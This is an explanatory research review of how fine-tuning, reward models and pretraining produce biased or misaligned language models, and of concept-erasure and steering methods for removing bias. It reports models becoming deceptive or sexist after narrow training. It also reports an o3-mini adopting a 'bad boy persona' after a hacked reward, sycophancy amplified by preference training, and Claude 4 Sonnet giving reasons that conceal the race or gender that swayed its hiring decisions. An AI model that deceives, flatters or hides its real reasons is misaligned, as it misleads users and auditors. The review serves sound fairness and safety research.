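Discrimination rose substantially in six of the eight models, so narrow training on bad examples often makes a model more prejudiced. But Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive and hardly more discriminatory, which would be surprising if one mechanism controlled both. However, the deception scores exaggerate this contrast. Between 46% and 70% of answers were already deceptive before training, so a Δ of 0.43 represents a much smaller rise in percentage points.

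The result for insecure code matters most for auditors. Averaged over the eight models, the misalignment rate on the eight questions from the original study was 0.00, but the discrimination measure rose by 0.18. A safety team that asked only those eight questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

Some of this increase may reflect lost competence rather than prejudice. Domingues and colleagues score discrimination against reference answers, so a model that fine-tuning has made less competent may score worse without being more prejudiced. Ministral-3-14B, which has the highest discrimination score, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability. For most datasets, training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, which suggests that the bad answers are responsible. The insecure code dataset has no control matched this closely. The results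 for each combination of model and dataset also come from only one training run.

### Persona vectors and screening training data

The toxic persona feature came from a search through 2.1 million features. A developer who already has a trait in mind, such as flattery, can compute a direction for it instead. Chen and colleagues introduced these directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, give the numbers behind the procedure:

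1. The researcher describes the trait, for example agreeing with users whether or not they are right.
2. From the description, the researcher prepares five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it.
3. The model answers 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 answers.
4. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that don't fit their prompt.
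5. The researcher averages the activations over each answer and subtracts one group's mean from the other's. The result is the persona vector v.

To screen a training dataset, Chen and colleagues compared each training answer with the answer the model would have given anyway. Let a be the average activation for the training answer and a′ the average for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The score for the example is

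(a − a′) · v / ‖v‖.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the activations are a = (4, 3) and a′ = (3, 1). The training answer scores 4.8 and the model's own answer 2.6, so the example pushes the model 2.2 units towards the trait. Subtracting the second score corrects for questions that produce a high score whatever the answer, as a question about murder might for malice. Chen and colleagues also found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model showed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

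Fairness researchers can't do the same with a gender direction. A training answer that lies far along the malice vector is probably malicious, but one that lies far along the gender direction may just be about a woman. Suppose a hiring dataset contains 500 women and 500 men with equal qualifications, with recommendations for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Each recommendation might be defensible on its own, so a researcher would have to compare the recommendation rates of the two groups to find the bias, and that comparison doesn't require interpretability.

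Checking training examples one by one can also miss the cause of misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality still rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The rate also rose for privacy questions, to 11.9–31.2%. The proposed explanation is that the models carried over behaviour from a context where it was right to one where it was wrong. To give an invented example, a shop assistant should accept a customer's taste in paint without question, but not a customer's demand for a male plumber. A screen for malicious text would be unlikely to flag the conversations about paint. Sexism can also increase in this way without anything like a toxic persona in the training data.

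### What forms during pretraining

If fine-tuning only strengthens a character the model already represents, that character must come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. They computed persona vectors for malice, flattery, rudeness and humour at 17 points in pretraining. A model at this stage doesn't follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex who intends harm and had the model continue a story in which he finds his neighbour's wallet.

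Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. Traits developed at different rates, with malice reaching its full effect after about 12 billion tokens and humour barely emerging by the end of pretraining.

The vectors continued to change, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The earliest vectors could still steer the finished chatbot, so later training seems to adjust how readily a model expresses a trait without building a new representation of it. Results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B.

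This fits Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment, but it doesn't mean that choosing better pretraining text would prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* compared four models pretrained on different data, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets.

Gender bias also develops during pretraining. In *Taking a Step Back* (2026), Van der Wal follows it first in an LSTM, an older type of language model, and then in transformers, the type behind current chatbots. He relates word statistics in the training text to bias in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word before the model combines it with others. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), an earlier paper on the LSTM, he and his colleagues found that the representation of gender passed through distinct phases and became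 concentrated in a smaller part of the embeddings. The model also represented male and female gender differently, so a simple correction could have introduced a new bias.

Gender associations and persona vectors may well have different sources. Both begin in pretraining and then change, but so does almost everything else a model learns, so this is weak evidence of a common cause. A model can learn to associate "nurse" with "she" from how often the words occur together, even within a single sentence, but to represent a malicious character it has to learn how a person's words and actions go together over a longer text. The studies also measured very different things, since the gender study started with single words in a small model and the persona study with whole answers from a model with 7 billion parameters.

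### Reward models as a common source

After pretraining, developers often train a reward model on human judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Any prejudice or preference for flattery in those judgements can pass into the scores and then into the language model.

This training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. In the standard method, a reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and predicts that people will prefer A with probability

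1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one 60% of the time, the reward model learns a difference in reward of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, between the two. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β that keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is nearly 60, so a model that used to flatter half the time now does so about 98% of the time. The same would happen if people slightly preferred answers favourable to one group.

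Christian and colleagues looked for such preferences in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They had ten open reward models score every token in the vocabulary as the answer to prompts that call for a value judgement, such as naming the best thing ever in one word. Ranking the scores shows which tokens a model rates highest and lowest, without anyone having to choose words to test. The rankings often differed between models, common words tended to score higher, and in some cases the scores for identity groups were skewed. Christian and colleagues suggest that these biases may be a side effect of training the models to penalise harmful text. For example, if words for a minority appear mostly in abusive examples, a reward model could learn to give low scores to the words themselves.

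A reward model's score for a single word is weak evidence of how it scores full answers, and weaker evidence of how the finished chatbot treats people. The method still suits both purposes, since the same ranking could reveal a preference for words of praise and agreement. More direct evidence on flattery comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which reported that people, and reward models trained on their judgements, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

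Training a model to flatter may also lead to other faults. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on flattering answers, the other misbehaviours they measured rose by 0.33 on average, more than twice the rise from fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice. But preference training can also work in the opposite direction, because what it teaches depends on which answers people preferred. In OLMo-3, it weakened the effect of steering towards flattery and malice more than any other training stage did.

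Wang and colleagues provide the clearest case of a faulty reward leading to prejudice. They took a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, that had no safety training and trained it with a grader that gave higher scores to less secure code. Before the code training, the model answered a question about gender roles by recommending equality. Afterwards, its chain of thought mentioned playing a "bad boy persona", and it answered that men should lead and women should support them. The grader scored only code, so it can't have rewarded sexism directly. This is a single published example, but models rewarded for bad advice mentioned such personas more often than models rewarded for good advice.

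### Common mechanism or common data

There is some evidence that openly expressed prejudice and malicious behaviour share a mechanism. Steering GPT-4o with a single feature, without any new training data, made it both malicious and bigoted. This may not be very surprising, because the feature responds to toxic speech, and racist and sexist remarks are a large part of that. It would be more surprising if the feature also changed decisions that involve no offensive language.

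Different kinds of misalignment don't all have the same mechanism. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with features for sarcasm and satire reduced its accuracy. A shared component also doesn't prove a shared fault. Izawa and colleagues traced persona vectors to three attention heads in each of two small models, and the same heads affected malice, flattery and humour. These heads seem to control a model's general manner, which would explain why they affect so many traits.

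The hiring and lending biases from the earlier sections are the hardest to explain with a toxic persona, because they favoured women and minority applicants. A character who thinks that men should lead would be unlikely to favour women. Training against offensive statements about minorities is a more plausible source, but the work on reward models tested single words, not decisions about applicants.

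A direct test would be to subtract the toxic persona feature from a model that gives malicious answers and also treats matched résumés differently, then measure both faults again. If the malicious answers disappeared but the difference in résumé treatment stayed the same, the two faults would share at most their training data, and a developer would have to repair each separately.

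## Removing an attribute or trait from a model's decisions

A developer who can't retrain a hiring model that favours one race can instead change its activations so that the later layers have no information about race. Fairness researchers call this method concept erasure. They first developed it for embeddings and other vectors that represent whole words or texts, and later researchers adapted it to chatbots.

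### Erasing an attribute from text representations

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for gender in word embeddings by subtracting pairs such as "he" and "she". They then set each neutral word's component along the main gender directions to zero. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that this mostly covered up the bias, because the embeddings still contained the information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, saw a weakness in choosing a few directions by hand. Their alternative, iterative nullspace projection, learns the directions from data:

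1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove from every vector x its component along w:

   x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and x = (5, 5). The classifier's sum w·x is 7, so x′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new sum is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same step gives every other vector a sum of zero, so the classifier can no longer distinguish between them.

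Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection to the embeddings of words that lean male or female. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it correctly 85% of the time.

Later work needed fewer steps. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference between the group means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the earlier method, and disturbed the other words less. Researchers now use the same subtraction of averages to find a gender direction in a chatbot. *LEACE* (2023) gave an exact solution. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if both groups have the same mean, so LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible average change to the vectors. It needs group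 labels to compute the edit, but can then apply it to unlabelled texts.

A nonlinear classifier can still tell two groups apart when their average activations are equal. For example, if men's activations are split evenly between −1 and 1 and women's are all at 0, both groups average zero, but the distance from zero separates them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they could in principle use information that a linear method leaves behind.

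*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder to remove an attribute, such as gender, from a vector. The first half of the autoencoder produces an erased vector, and the second half reconstructs the original from the erased vector and the attribute's label. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the erased vector and the attribute. On biographies from 28 professions, the method cut the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56%, close to chance, while a classifier could still name the profession 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, profession accuracy was about 61% at the same level of erasure. The method's guarantee assumes that gender is independent of all the information worth keeping, which is rarely true of real biographies.

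### Affine concept editing

In a chatbot, researchers often have no label for each token, so they find a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, then edit along it while the model runs. The simplest edit sets the activation's component along that direction to zero. But the model may never normally produce that value, and later layers may not process it properly.

Affine concept editing moves the activation to a neutral value instead. Let u be the direction, scaled to length 1, and let r₁ and r₂ be the mean activations of the two groups. The neutral value is halfway between their positions along u:

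b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2.

The edit then changes an activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u.

Suppose activations along the gender direction u average 3.0 for women and 1.0 for men, so the neutral point b is 2.0. An activation at 2.7 moves by −0.7 and one at 1.2 moves by +0.8, so both end at 2.0. Their components perpendicular to u do not change. Setting their components along u to zero instead would move them by −2.7 and −1.2, to a point below both means.

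Karvonen and Marks applied this formula to race and gender at every token and every layer. They first divided each entry of the difference between the means by its standard deviation, so that entries with naturally large values didn't dominate the direction. In early trials, setting the positions to zero worked for two of their models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### The hiring study

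Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real résumés for IT jobs, discarded nine very long ones, and varied the names and pronouns to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet, along with four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B.

Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to look for hidden assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of equal opportunity at length. These warnings seemed to work in simple prompts, as earlier studies had found, and all four open models had gaps below 2 points.

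The gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. Mistral's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking these three models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap averaged 12 points over the four warnings, and some single combinations reached 15.

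The consistent preference for Black and female candidates was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's description of itself, which suggests that those passages did not cause it.

Claude 4 Sonnet had learned to reason at length before answering. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. It accepted one résumé from "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker", partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

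#### Results of the edit

The edit requires access to activations, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the four open models. They derived the race and gender directions from short decision scenarios written by a language model, which were quite unlike the résumés. The edit still reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all.

The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic prompts.

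| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of the bias. This seems unlikely for Gemma-3 12B. Even if the edit closed a 12-point racial gap entirely by raising the less favoured group's interview rate, the average rate would rise by only 6 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made the model more lenient towards all candidates. An employer could correct this by adjusting the interview threshold, but only after noticing the problem.

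Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names. They added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one of similar standing, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap too. This is the most useful result, because an employer who only deleted names would have missed the bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* also reports demographic bias from subtle cues in anonymised résumés.

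The college test helps to show whether the models react to race or to something else that a name suggests, a question raised by the hiring example at the start. A direction taken from names in invented scenarios also removed an effect of colleges in real résumés, and race is the most obvious thing the names and colleges share. Social class could still be part of it, because both may suggest class too.

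The study covered only two races and two genders, and its prompts contained no detailed job descriptions. The edit does not address the model's general associations, such as the one between nurses and women, and Karvonen and Marks did not intend it to.

### Smaller models and later tests

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with smaller models. They asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to decide on invented university and job applications with Asian, Black, Latino and White names. Gemma favoured White applicants most, the opposite of the bias in the hiring study.

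They looked for race in a 500-dimensional subspace of the activation instead of a single direction. They trained the subspace so that, when they replaced this part of one applicant's activation with another applicant's, the model would answer as if they had swapped the names. For university admissions, it did so in up to 85% of test cases. To reduce the bias, they replaced this part of every activation with its average over all races, or removed it.

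The bias score in the table is the standard deviation of the decisions across the four races for the same qualifications. It runs from 0, when race makes no difference, to 50.

| Change to Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Prompt says not to discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 20.3 | 44% |
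| Race subspace averaged | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Race subspace removed | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Random subspace removed | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Removing a random subspace produced a perfect bias score because the model rejected everyone, so a bias score means little without the acceptance rate. Averaging the race subspace roughly halved the bias without making the model reject everyone, while instructing the model not to discriminate increased the bias.

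Averaging the subspace from admissions also reduced bias in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7, but it did not work in every setting. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same university applications as a bulleted list, averaging it cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the applications stated race outright, it did no better than replacing the whole activation with an average. With Llama, they reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

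Karvonen and Marks took their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another, partly because they knew of these failures. Their larger models may represent race more consistently, or an edit at every layer may be more robust than one at a single layer. The two studies differ in both models and methods, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the hiring edit in 2026, but newer studies are relevant to parts of it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on more than 24,000 paired applications each. OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no significant racial gap in 2026. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a preference for women as widespread, but suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed. Editing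 to a neutral point makes sense if the direction of bias can change. A developer who steered a model against a pro-White bias would have to reverse the steering for the next model, whereas an edit to the midpoint works whichever group the model favours.

A model can also treat groups equally while its activations still distinguish them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model approved 27.1% of one version and 27.3% of the other, and its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. The average difference between its activations for the two versions grew from layer to layer, then almost disappeared in the last one.

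To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White names. In some middle layers, nearly all the approvals became rejections. Adding the difference between two names of the same race had much less effect. The opposite edit, towards the White average, rarely turned a Black applicant's rejection into an approval, but in Qwen2.5-14B it changed decisions more often than the first edit did.

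The difference was naturally only about 1% of the size of an activation, so multiplying it by 40 is a very large change. The experiment shows that a strong racial signal could sway the model, but not that one does in ordinary use. But this is one of the models that Karvonen and Marks found to be fair in simple prompts and biased in realistic ones, so the racial information it normally ignores may affect its decisions when the prompt changes. Sparse autoencoders found no feature for race in this model, so an auditor who relied on them could have concluded that there was nothing to erase.

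### Deleting features by hand

In SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, a person decides what to remove from a classifier:

1. A program measures how much each sparse autoencoder feature affects the classifier's output.
2. A person inspects the most influential features and marks those that are irrelevant to the task.
3. The program sets the marked features to zero.
4. The researcher can then train the classifier a little further without them.

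Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a classifier to distinguish nurses from professors using only biographies of female nurses and male professors. On balanced examples, where gender did not predict profession, the classifier was right only 63% of the time. After SHIFT and further training, its accuracy rose to 93%, as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced examples from the start.

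*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too easy to be a strong test. The table gives the accuracy on balanced examples and on the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. None of the SHIFT results includes the further training.

| Correction | All examples | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 marked features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
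| SHIFT, only the 10 features of single words | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 features | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Deleting "she", "his", "Mrs" and similar words from the text | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Most of SHIFT's effect came from ten features that respond to individual words. Deleting the words themselves worked even better, although that classifier read an earlier layer; on the layer that SHIFT used, it reached 86.5%. A commenter on the post accepts the criticism but points out that SHIFT did work as intended, since the classifier did not simply relearn gender from what remained. The commenter adds that a person reading a list of features might discover a misleading cue that nobody had thought of, whereas deleting words requires knowing about the cue in advance.

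With SHIFT, a person has to make the hard decision about which features to remove. Gender is plainly irrelevant to whether a biography describes a nurse, but a feature for gaps in employment would be harder to judge, because it could indicate less experience or time spent raising children.

### The limits of ignoring an attribute

Affine editing aims to make a model treat counterfactual pairs equally, which is only one of several conflicting fairness standards. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier that ignores an attribute doesn't in general have equal error rates across groups, although the two properties were correlated in their experiments.

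The earlier loan example shows why. In group A, 60 of 100 applicants would repay, and in group B, 30 of 100. Let m₁ be the average score that a model gives to people who would repay and m₀ the average for those who would not. If these averages are the same in both groups, the groups' overall averages differ by

(0.6 − 0.3)(m₁ − m₀).

Linear erasure requires this difference to be zero. Either m₁ equals m₀, so the average score is the same for people who would repay and people who would not, or the average scores must differ between groups among people with the same outcome. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any representation in which the outcome and the attribute are associated.

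Suppose a perfect model gives 1 to applicants who would repay and 0 to everyone else, and the average score is 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B. When the group labels are known, *LEACE* shifts each group's average to the overall average, here 0.45, by subtracting 0.15 from every score in A and adding 0.15 to every score in B. Applicants who would repay then score 0.85 in A and 1.15 in B. A lender that required a score of 1 would refuse all of these reliable applicants in A and approve all of them in B. A threshold of 0.5 would avoid this, so the harm depends on how the lender uses the scores.

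He and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-rays. They wanted to share a model's embeddings for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing who had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After erasure with LEACE, the embeddings still revealed who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the embeddings did worse at finding the tubes than a guess from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues therefore equalise the means separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. This recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under ordinary erasure. However, fitting the edit requires each person's true outcome, which an employer usually doesn't know for the candidates it rejected.

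Some decisions depend on the attribute. Suppose a blood value below 12 indicates disease in women and a value below 13 indicates it in men. A model that ignores sex must use one threshold for everyone. At 12 it misses men with values between 12 and 13, and at 13 it raises false alarms for women in the same range. When Bürger and colleagues deleted the patient's sex from the record in their thyroid experiment, the model's correct diagnoses fell by about a fifth. A neutral midpoint between male and female would be the wrong target for such a model, because the average of the two thresholds is not the right threshold for either sex.

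#### When a lower score means fewer answers

Removing a bias direction can also improve a bias score without changing what the model prefers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer. A text might mention an older and a younger colleague, for example, and ask which of them is forgetful, so that the right answer is "unknown". The score for these questions is

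share answered × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1).

If a model names someone in 90% of cases and follows the stereotype in 70% of those, it scores 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. If it names someone in only 45% of cases and still follows the stereotype in 70% of those, the score halves to 0.18.

When Li and colleagues removed a stereotype direction from Qwen2.5-7B, its bias score on questions about age fell from 0.34 to 0.10, but the share of questions it answered also fell, from 98% to 65%. On age questions whose text contained the answer, the bias score rose slightly. Across six categories, the edited model switched to "unknown" on about a fifth of the questions it could have answered from the text. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, answered almost as often after the edit, and its preference on the answerable questions moved away from the stereotype in all six categories tested.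 Developers therefore have to measure the answer rate for each model.

A comment under the SHIFT post objects more broadly that a model that can't represent an attribute also can't recognise a disadvantage connected with it. This objection applies less to an edit made while the model runs, because a developer can switch the edit on when the model ranks candidates and off when it reviews the rankings for discrimination.

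### Why the recipe transfers poorly to misalignment

Applying the same formula to a deception direction would move answers to the wrong target, the midpoint between deceptive and honest. If deceptive answers average 3.0 along the direction and honest answers average 1.0, affine editing would move both a deceptive answer at 2.7 and an honest one at 1.2 to 2.0. A candidate whose apparent gender is halfway between male and female can still get a fair decision, but developers wouldn't want a model that is halfway between honest and deceptive.

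The developer could instead set the target to 1.0, but this would steer the model towards a preferred value, and the direction would have to meet a stricter requirement. In hiring, the edited activations only need to be the same for everyone. For deception, the chosen value has to produce honesty in every situation, including a legitimate conversation about lying. A model has to represent deception to summarise a fraud trial or warn a user about a scam.

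Training data are also harder to get for deception than for dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) extracted a dialect direction from 7,000 pairs of sentences in African American and standard English. Pairs for deception usually come from telling the model to lie, and Kumar's probes for instructed lies failed on other kinds of deception. Karvonen and Marks could take their directions from invented scenarios and use them on real résumés, but a developer has no comparable reason to expect that removing a direction for instructed lies will also stop uninstructed ones.

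Removing a direction that reliably represents a trait might still leave the cause of the behaviour in place. A hiring model without information about race can still decide by qualifications, which is what the employer wanted. But if a model lies because training rewarded it for hiding mistakes, weakening its representation of lying may leave it just as likely to hide them, perhaps by omitting information.

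The edit can also remove the evidence of whether it worked. Once every activation has the same value along the deception direction, a probe along that direction gives every answer the same score, whether or not the model still deceives. He and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in erasure, where a linear probe retrained on the data used to fit LEACE must perform at chance by construction. A researcher studying hiring can check the edit without a probe by comparing the model's decisions on matched résumés. Deception often has no such outside test, so a developer who edits along its direction may lose one of the few ways to detect it. Honesty steering in audits has a related weakness, since it led some models to report faults they didn't have.

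Editing works better for traits that somebody can judge from the text alone. Simai and colleagues used their autoencoder to steer Qwen2.5-7B from toxic towards non-toxic writing. The mildest setting reduced an automatic toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074. The strongest reduced it to 0.018, but the text became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. The target was the non-toxic end rather than a midpoint, and a classifier could check the result without looking inside the model. The same kind of edit can weaken a model's safeguards. Simai and colleagues warn that people could use their method to steer models towards harmful behaviour, and Nguyen and Tan give the same warning about theirs.

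With SHIFT, a person can delete a feature from a reward model without choosing a neutral value for it. If a feature for agreement with the user raised the scores of wrong answers, deleting it might produce a chatbot that flatters users less. The SHIFT post proposes this experiment, but its authors knew of no research that had separated flattery from correctness in a reward model. The two are harder to separate than gender and profession, because users are often right, and a correct answer then has to agree with them.

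## Checking what else an intervention changed

A developer who deletes a flattery feature from a reward model will probably check that the chatbot flatters users less and still agrees with them when they are right. The deletion might also change how the chatbot treats job applicants, but the developer has little reason to run a résumé test. Similarly, an edit that closes a racial gap in hiring could make a model agree more readily with a recruiter's mistakes. The general-knowledge test on which affine editing lowered Gemma-3 12B's score would not detect this change.

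Geometry gives one reason to expect such effects. In the earlier two-number example, moving an activation by the gender direction d = (3, 1) left a hiring score with weights (−1, 3) unchanged, because the two vectors are perpendicular. Suppose the model also uses this activation to decide how strongly to agree with the user, with weights r = (1, 1). The same move changes that score by

r·d = (1 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 4.

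Models seem to represent more concepts in an activation than it has entries, so the directions for those concepts can't all be perpendicular. Some edits will therefore change concepts the developer didn't mean to change. Developers can only find out whether this affects the model's behaviour by testing it.

### Measuring entanglement

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, use the word entanglement for unintended changes in other behaviours when a developer steers one. To measure it, they run n tests that have nothing to do with the target, before and after the intervention. If y is the score on a test before and y′ the score after, then

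entanglement = √( sum of (y′ − y)² over the n tests / n ).

Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in the other test scores. Suppose an edit against racial bias changes four other test scores by +2, −1, 0 and +6 percentage points. The squares are 4, 1, 0 and 36, their mean is 10.25, and the square root of that is about 3.2. The plain average is lower, at 1.75, because the −1 cancels some of the gains and the change of 6 doesn't get the extra weight that squaring gives it. Changes of +6 and −6 would cancel completely, giving a plain average of zero but an entanglement of 6.

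Squaring also removes the sign, so improvements count as much as harms. If the last change were −6 instead of +6, entanglement would still be 3.2. This makes sense for tests on which neither direction is better. For example, Siu and colleagues score political views by how often a model prefers the left-leaning of two opinions, and their choice to count left-leaning rather than right-leaning answers was arbitrary. A developer trying to reduce hallucination does not intend a political shift in either direction.

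A developer can't tell from a figure of 3.2 whether the edit did harm, so somebody has to look at the separate changes. The figure also includes noise. If two runs of the same unedited model typically differ by 2 points on each test, an edit with no effect will have an entanglement of about 2.

### Side effects in small models

Siu and colleagues tried five steering methods, including affine concept editing, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their 17 datasets cover seven areas, including reasoning, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery. They steered the models against bias, against hallucination (claims that contradict the prompt or have no factual support) and, in further experiments, towards answering harmful requests.

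Steering against bias improved bias scores by less than 20% even where it worked. The models may have had little bias left to remove on these tests, or steering may be poor at making subtle changes. Steering against bias also changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen, in ways that Siu and colleagues could not predict.

Steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. In one setting, it also made Llama agree far more often with toxic statements about social groups. A safety team that measured only hallucination would have missed this increase.

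Conditional steering is meant to limit side effects by intervening only when a prompt resembles the kind that needs it. It worked fairly well for hallucination in general, but poorly for bias. Questions that reveal bias look much like ordinary requests, so the steering probably switched on too often. A simpler precaution was to reject any steering direction that greatly changed the model's responses to ordinary requests. Without this check, entanglement (unintended changes to other behaviours) often more than doubled.

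Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% throughout. After steering, developers most often run tests of reasoning and knowledge, which were the least likely to reveal a side effect in these results.

Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing the improvement on the target by the entanglement. This ratio can be misleading. One method reduced bias only slightly, but it had the best ratios for bias, 7.1 in Gemma and 8.7 in Qwen, because its side effects were even smaller. A negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse, because entanglement can't be negative, but Siu and colleagues interpret it as meaning that the side effects outweigh the gain.

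### Anthropic's study of feature steering

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test of side effects, used Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now long out of date. The researchers chose 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, and added each to the model's activations at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's general knowledge stayed nearly intact between −5 and 5, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range, whichever feature they used.

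One feature, labelled "gender bias awareness", had the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. As Durmus and colleagues (2024) raised its strength from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score on BBQ rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. In an example from their *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, they asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered versions with "she" and with "he". At a strength of 5, it wrote only "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession.

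The feature's label came from the texts in which it was active, and a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias does not necessarily make a model less biased. The political features also had unexpected effects. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 4.

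Two other features, for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. This was the study's most promising result, although the neutrality feature also slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ. The drop could mean that the model answered "unknown" too often, a problem Li and colleagues later observed after removing a stereotype direction.

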